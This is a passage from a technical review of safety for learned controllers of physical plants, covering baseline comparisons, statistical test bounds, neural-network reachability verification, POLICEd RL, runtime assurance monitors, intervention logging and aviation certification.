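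| Lawrence, Banker and Mesbah | Neural network | A reward term for the state limit |
| Liebeskind and colleagues | PI | Forecasts of changes in the temperature band |
| Schulte and colleagues, uneven track | MPC | The track's force in its model |

The same problem can exaggerate the benefit of adding learning to MPC. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) reports that a learned terminal cost, which accounts for everything beyond the horizon, reduced squared tracking error by 77% to 86% compared with an MPC that had the same horizon and a terminal cost of zero. Designers commonly take a terminal cost from the LQR equations, as in Fink's controller, so an MPC with that terminal cost would be a more useful baseline.

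Some findings do not depend on how well the LQR baseline performed. Agyei and colleagues' best policies stayed stable under a combination of saturation and lag that was not in their training. Arora and colleagues' policy still broke limits after training with probabilistic termination, and it failed to dock in about a fifth of episodes.

A study needs at least four controllers to measure the effect of learning itself: a classical and a learned one that both account for the limits, and one of each kind that does not. The underwater-vehicle and docking studies include no classical controller that accounts for the limits, and *MPCritic* includes no ordinary neural network trained to respect them.

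Liebeskind and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the algorithm from the effect of how the limit is treated, because it varies the treatment within each algorithm. Switching from a weight of 2 to the strict version raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by about 30% for the learned controllers. Switching between algorithms at a weight of 2 changed energy use by at most 2%. The algorithm mattered more for violations, which were about twice as large for the learned controllers at that weight, although part of that gap may come from the additional information MPC received.

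## What each approach can promise in a deployed system

Comparisons like these measure how controllers behave on average over a chosen set of tests. Before connecting a controller to a real plant, an engineer also needs a reason to expect that the next run will stay within the limits. That reason can be a proof, a statistical estimate from tests, or a monitor that intervenes during operation.

### How each kind of assurance fails

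A proof covers every state in a specified set, including untested ones, but only for a model of the plant. For example, the cart's invariant set no longer guarantees a stop once the brakes are worn. A sensor fault can also invalidate the guarantee. If the position reading is half a metre too low, a cart moving at 4 m/s starts braking at 6.5 m instead of 6 m and hits the end stop at 1.4 m/s.

A verification result also depends on the assumed timing of the commands. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that verify neural controllers. Three tools proved that a network would keep a pendulum's angle within its limits during a set period. A fourth found a violation because it assumed that the network updated its command continuously instead of every 0.05 s.

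An estimate from tests needs no model if the tests use the real plant, but it applies only to conditions like those tested. A monitor can protect the plant even when nobody understands the controller, provided the monitor detects danger in time and has a working backup.

| Fault | Proof | Estimate from tests | Monitor with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant differs from the model | Void beyond the error the proof allows for | Void if the tests used the same wrong model | May intervene too late |
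| Sensor fault | Void unless the proof covers an error of that size | Void unless the tests included the fault | Void if the monitor relies on the faulty sensor |
| State unlike those in training | Holds inside the proved set | Void unless the tests included such states | Holds if the backup can recover from that state |
| Lost actuator power | Void unless the proof allows for the loss | Void unless the tests included the loss | Void if the backup needs the lost power |

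### What a clean test record is worth

If a controller's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent test runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which is the highest failure rate compatible with n violation-free runs at 95% confidence.

A thousand clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. A machine that does a thousand runs a day could still fail about three times daily. The engineer would need about three million clean runs to show with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, and would have to start the count again after retraining the policy.

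*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated car that showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, even though a verifier found a possible violation after only three time steps. An automatic repair then changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space, and the verifier accepted the repaired controller. The test runs had almost never entered several of those regions.

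This does not prove that the original controller was unsafe, because the verifier works with sets that are slightly too large and can raise false alarms. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the repaired regions contained rare failures or only false alarms.

### When the limit moves

Limits can change after deployment. For example, the cart's end stop might move from 10 m to 8 m when someone installs a new machine beside the track.

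With a safety filter, the engineer replaces 10 with 8 in the barrier function, which becomes h = 8 − x − v²/4. At 4 m/s, the filter now forces full braking by the 4 m mark instead of the 6 m mark. In an MPC, the engineer makes the same change to the position limit and the terminal set. The target of 9.7 m also has to change, since the cart can no longer reach it.

The timing of the change also matters. A cart at 5 m moving at 4 m/s is safe with the old end stop, because full braking would bring it to rest at x + v²/4 = 9 m. With the new end stop, the same cart would hit the stop at 2 m/s even under full braking. The engineer should therefore change the number only when the cart's state is also safe under the new limit, for example when it is standing still at the start of the track.

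For other plants, changing one number may not be enough. The cart's safe set has a formula, but the blimp's safe set in the fifth section had to be calculated numerically on millions of grid points. A new obstacle would require a new calculation, and until that finished, the old result would not protect the blimp from the obstacle.

A policy trained for one end stop keeps braking for that position even if the stop moves, so the engineer has to retrain it (see the sixth section). A policy that receives the distance to the end stop as an input can adapt, but only within the range of distances used in training. If training covered end stops between 7 m and 12 m, tests in that range are weak evidence of how the policy will brake for an end stop at 5 m.

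The cart's motion does not depend on its position on the track, so the engineer can also add 2 m to the measured position before passing it to the old policy. The policy then brakes 2 m earlier and stops at 7.7 m. The same method would fail for an oven with a lower temperature limit, because an oven loses heat at a different rate at each temperature.

Putting a filter with the new limit around the old policy keeps the cart safe, but the policy's target is still 9.7 m, so the filter has to override the policy for as long as the cart stands at the end stop.

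### Proving that a neural controller is safe

To verify a trained network, an engineer has to reason about the network and the plant together. The usual method, reachability analysis, follows a whole set of states instead of a single run:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible initial state.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands the network can give for states in the box.
3. Calculate a new box that contains every state the plant could reach under those commands.
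4. Check that neither the new box nor the motion towards it touches a forbidden state, then repeat from the new box.

If no box touches a forbidden state, no real run can reach one within the time covered, assuming the model is right. If a box does touch one, the failure may be real, or the verifier's boxes may be too large.

The boxes can grow quickly. Suppose the next state is x + u and the network's command is u = −0.5x, so x halves at every step. Starting from the range −1 to 1 for x, a crude verifier computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u and adds the two ranges, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. This calculation ignores that u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten steps the computed range is ±58, while the true state is within ±0.001.

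Modern tools avoid much of this growth by tracking how the command depends on the state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such tool proves that a quantity F(x) is positive throughout a box. The tool finds a linear function that never exceeds F in the box and calculates that function's minimum, which always lies at a corner. If the minimum is positive, so is F. Otherwise, the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where a linear function can fit F more closely, and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

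According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, growing errors restrict this kind of analysis to a finite period. One exception is when the set of reachable states at one step lies inside the set at the previous step, because the plant can then never leave that earlier set. Kresse and colleagues used this test to certify cruise controllers for unlimited time.

Another way to cover unlimited time is to check a condition on single steps. With a barrier function h and a trained policy π, the verifier checks that

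∇h·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) for every state with h(x) ≥ 0.

Here f gives the plant's motion under the policy's command, and α is a positive constant. The condition above requires the network's own action to be safe in each state, whereas a safety filter requires only that some safe action exists. A network that meets the condition therefore does not need the filter as long as the model is accurate. *Vancomycert* describes a related approach, in which engineers prove that a range of actions is safe in each state and then check that the network always chooses from that range.

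Training can make a network easier to verify. One method searches for states that break the condition and adds them to the training data. Another uses the verifier's own bounds as part of the training objective. Li and colleagues report that, in a test on a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, the verifier finished five times faster on a network trained this way.

### POLICEd RL

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) makes verification much simpler by controlling the shape of the policy near the limit. The method applies to a limit of the form C·s ≤ d, where s is the state and C is a row of fixed weights. The states with C·s between d − r and d form a buffer of width r just inside the limit. A plant that starts below the buffer must cross it to break the limit, so the policy only has to push the plant back throughout the buffer.

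Bouvier and colleagues force the policy to be affine in the buffer, meaning that its output there is a fixed matrix times the state plus a constant. This avoids having to check the policy at a great many points in the buffer, as an ordinary network would require. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, are already affine within separate regions of the input. Adding an offset in each layer places the whole buffer in one of these regions.

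If the plant's motion is also affine, the rate at which C·s changes is an affine function of the state. The rate at any point in the buffer is then a weighted average of the rates at the corners, so if it is negative at every corner, it is negative throughout the buffer.

Most plants are not exactly affine. Let ε be the largest error of an affine approximation to the rate at which C·s changes in the buffer. The condition at each corner v becomes

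C·f(v, π(v)) ≤ −2ε.

The two ε's account for the difference between the real plant and the approximation, one at the corner and the other at the interior state.

For example, suppose a point in a unit square moves at most 0.1 in each direction per step toward a target at (0.9, 0.9). It must not cross a horizontal barrier from (0.4, 0.7) to (1, 0.7) from below. The buffer below the barrier must be at least 0.1 deep, or the point could jump over it in one step, so its corners are (0.4, 0.6), (1, 0.6), (1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.7). This plant is exactly linear, so ε is zero. The engineer trains the policy until its vertical command is zero or negative at all four corners. The trained policy first pushes the point away from the barrier, then steers it toward the target.

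Bouvier and colleagues also trained a simulated seven-joint arm to reach a target without crossing a forbidden surface. The table gives the results of 500 test episodes:

| Method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| PPO with a learned barrier function | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
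| TD3 with a penalty | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| POLICEd RL without a penalty | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |

The last row shows that the affine buffer is not enough by itself. Training still has to find a policy that meets the condition at the corners. Nothing guarantees that it will, but the engineer can check the corners to see whether it has.

Several other problems can invalidate the guarantee or prevent engineers from obtaining it. Engineers usually estimate ε from samples of the plant's behaviour, and an estimate that is too low invalidates the proof. The number of corners doubles with each added state variable, so a box has 1,024 corners with ten variables and about a billion with thirty. The buffer is fixed before training, so if the limit moves inward, the engineer has to define a new buffer and retrain the policy.

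The action must also affect the limited quantity immediately. The cart's acceleration does this for a speed limit but not for a position limit. For a position limit, an engineer could instead limit x + v to 10. The rate of change of this sum is v + a, which the brakes can hold at or below zero at speeds up to 2 m/s. If something else kept the cart below that speed, it would never pass 10 m, although it would have to brake earlier than necessary.

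### How far verification had scaled by 2026

Sasaki and colleagues describe a competition that gives a good picture of the state of the art in July 2026. It tested four tools on 12 tasks. The networks had at most five hidden layers, about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | State variables | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
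| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal | 4 | 6 s | Proved by two tools |
| Aircraft stays within position and angle limits | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit near another craft | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

The number of state variables alone does not determine the difficulty. On the quadrotor task, a third tool could complete the proof only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its size. The spacecraft has only four state variables, and its reinforcement-learning policy obeyed the speed limit in simulation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the form of that limit, which rises nonlinearly with distance from the other craft.

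On the obstacle task, the way a network was trained greatly affected how long it took to verify. One tool needed 412 s to verify a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2 s for one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

The tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025. The main change was that one tool became faster. The networks are still far smaller than those that other tools can analyse without a plant attached.

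In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues certified three controllers of a different kind on the spacecraft docking task. Each controller divides the state space into cells and gives a single command in each cell, which removes the need to bound a network's output. None of the three was the network that the competition's tools had failed on.

Their method also repairs a controller that fails verification. When the verifier finds a possible collision, the method looks for a safer command in the preceding cell. If none exists, it goes back another step, because the command that caused the failure may have come much earlier, as it does when the cart coasts past 6 m. In the cruise-control task, it repaired and certified all five controllers in an average of about 19 s each, given only the requirement that the cars not collide. When the controllers instead received another 200,000 steps of ordinary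 training with a safety objective, none was safe in every test. The method has so far worked only on plants with few state variables.

### Runtime assurance

For larger networks, engineers can leave the controller unverified and verify a simpler system that supervises it. In a runtime assurance architecture, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches control of the plant to a backup controller when necessary.

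1. **The monitor makes a prediction.** At every sample, it calculates where the cart would be after 0.1 s of the learned policy's command, and whether full braking could still stop it in time from there.
2. **The switching rule decides.** If the answer is yes, the command goes through. At 4 m/s, the monitor accepts coasting up to 5.6 m but accepts full acceleration only up to 5.18 m.
3. **The backup takes over.** If the policy asks to coast at 5.7 m, the backup brakes fully and the cart stops at 9.7 m.
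4. **The return rule hands control back.** The policy resumes once the cart is clearly safe, for example when x + v²/4 falls below 9.5.

The rule for returning control needs as much thought as the rule for switching to the backup. Under full braking, x + v²/4 stays constant, so the cart stops with this value still at 9.7 and never satisfies the return rule. The backup must either reverse the cart to below 9.5 m or leave it standing until a person restarts it. Returning control immediately would avoid this problem but could cause the chattering described in the fifth section.

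The monitor and backup have to be simple enough to verify, and they should not share the learned controller's weak points. If the monitor and the learned controller rely on the same faulty position sensor, the monitor can approve commands that lead to a collision.

Sherifi describes several kinds of monitor for aircraft. Some check the state of the whole system, and others intervene when a network's confidence drops below a threshold. The second kind can miss failures, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Other components choose the monitor that suits the situation and decide when to switch to the backup.

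Stopping is not always a safe backup, because a robot that stops partway through an action can create a new hazard (Gill-Lakhowal, *Physical AI Safety*, 2026). A robot that halts while holding a heavy part over a conveyor may be more dangerous than one that finishes putting it down. Gill-Lakhowal recommends deciding in advance how the robot should leave each action, then, at random moments in tests, withdrawing its permission to act and comparing its behaviour with the plan. Existing industrial standards for machine states and batch processes may already define some of these exits, but engineers need to check that they cover every action.

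### An arm that changes controllers near its joint limits

Switching can also improve performance. *Extreme Motion Generation via Hybrid Null-Space Control for Straight-Line Path Following* (Yuan, Wan and Harada, 2026) covers how to keep a seven-joint arm following a straight line for as long as possible, as in welding or coating. The run ends when a joint reaches its limit or the tool leaves its permitted position or angle.

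Following the line fixes only three of the arm's seven degrees of freedom, so a controller can use the other four to keep the joints away from their limits. A classical controller does this using only the current position. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can plan further ahead, but its training included few positions near the limits.

The combined design measures how close the arm is to a joint limit:

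ρ = the largest value, over all joints, of (distance from the middle of the joint's range) / (half the range).

When ρ reaches 0.98, the classical controller takes over. The policy resumes only when ρ falls below 0.94. For a joint that can turn 100° either way, these thresholds are 98° and 94°. The classical controller pulls each joint towards the middle of its range, so ρ can fall below 0.94 again.

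| Controller | Average path length, 10,000 tasks | Average on the 2,642 easiest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.45 m | 0.53 m |
| Learned | 0.53 m | 0.74 m |
| Combined | 0.57 m | 0.81 m |

The gap between the thresholds reduced switching with almost no effect on path length. With both thresholds at 0.98, the arm changed controllers an average of 1.43 times per run. Lowering the return threshold to 0.94 cut this to 0.44, while the path length, measured against the best known result for each task, stayed at about 91%. Handing over much earlier, at 0.85, lowered the path-length figure to 86%.

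The design resembles runtime assurance but does not provide it. Yuan and colleagues built it for reach and did not prove that the classical controller can always keep the arm within its limits. The switch also does not depend on speed. This is reasonable for an arm whose controllers command joint velocities. On the cart, though, a switch at 98% of the track would start braking at 9.8 m, which is far too late for a cart moving at 4 m/s.

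### Why interventions should be logged

A plant with a good filter or monitor can appear to work normally while its main controller is failing. The backup prevents violations, so none are recorded, and the number of interventions may be the only sign that something has changed.

The overall risk also depends on how often the backup intervenes. If it fails once in 1,000 interventions, the engineer can expect a failure about every 19 years with one intervention a week, but about every six weeks with one an hour.

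A rise in the rate can have several causes:

- The plant has changed, for example because of worn brakes or a heavier load.
- A sensor has drifted, so the monitor or the controller receives wrong measurements.
- The plant is operating in conditions that were rare in training.
- Someone has moved a limit, changed the monitor's threshold or installed a new version of the policy.

To tell these causes apart, the log should contain the state, the proposed and executed commands, the threshold in force and the software versions. For instance, if the cart stops less sharply than the model predicts after each intervention, the brakes are a more likely cause than the policy. If the end stop has moved to 8 m, the log for the old policy would instead show one long series of interventions while the cart stands at the new limit.

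If a plant averages four independent interventions a day, seven in one day is unremarkable, but twelve or more should occur by chance only about once in three years. A sudden fall also deserves attention, because the monitor may have stopped working.

### Evidence from spacecraft

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers on applications from attitude control to planetary landing and concluded that most of the evidence for learned controllers in space still comes from simulation. They also found that the reported advantages over conventional methods depended on the chosen baseline, as in the previous section's comparisons.

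Many of the reviewed designs limit what the learned policy can do. In one, the policy chooses a velocity and a conventional controller carries it out. In another, tested in simulation, a barrier-function filter corrects the policy's commands as a spacecraft captures an object. A third uses runtime assurance during training to enforce a speed limit.

Lu and colleagues caution that the performance of such a design should be attributed to the whole system. A successful mission with a filter and a conventional controller would therefore be good evidence that the combination works, but weak evidence that the policy could fly alone.

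### Certification in aviation

Aviation standards are designed for software that engineers write to meet explicit requirements. Learned controllers do not fit these standards, as Sherifi, an engineer at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, explained in December 2024. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, every line of code must trace back to a requirement, and the code must meet every requirement. Nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement.

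The standard's structural coverage checks have a similar problem. They measure how much of the code the tests have run, which helps reveal unused or unintended functions. In a simple neural network, one input runs nearly every line of code, so full coverage provides almost no evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have:

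| Level | Role of the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people gather information or make decisions |
| 2 | Decides and acts under human oversight, and a person can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts with more autonomy, but a person can still override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

A learned controller that moves an aircraft's control surfaces directly would belong at level 2 or above. ARP6983, the industry standard being developed when Sherifi wrote, focused on level 1.

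For the higher levels, Sherifi suggests certifying the surrounding system by established methods and making a separate argument for the learned part. That argument must show that the intended behaviour is complete and correct, that the controller delivers it in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else the controller does has no unacceptable effect. Sherifi thinks a system certified this way could be deployed if a backup procedure runs alongside the learned controller. This is one engineer's reading of the rules, not an official statement of what regulators will accept.
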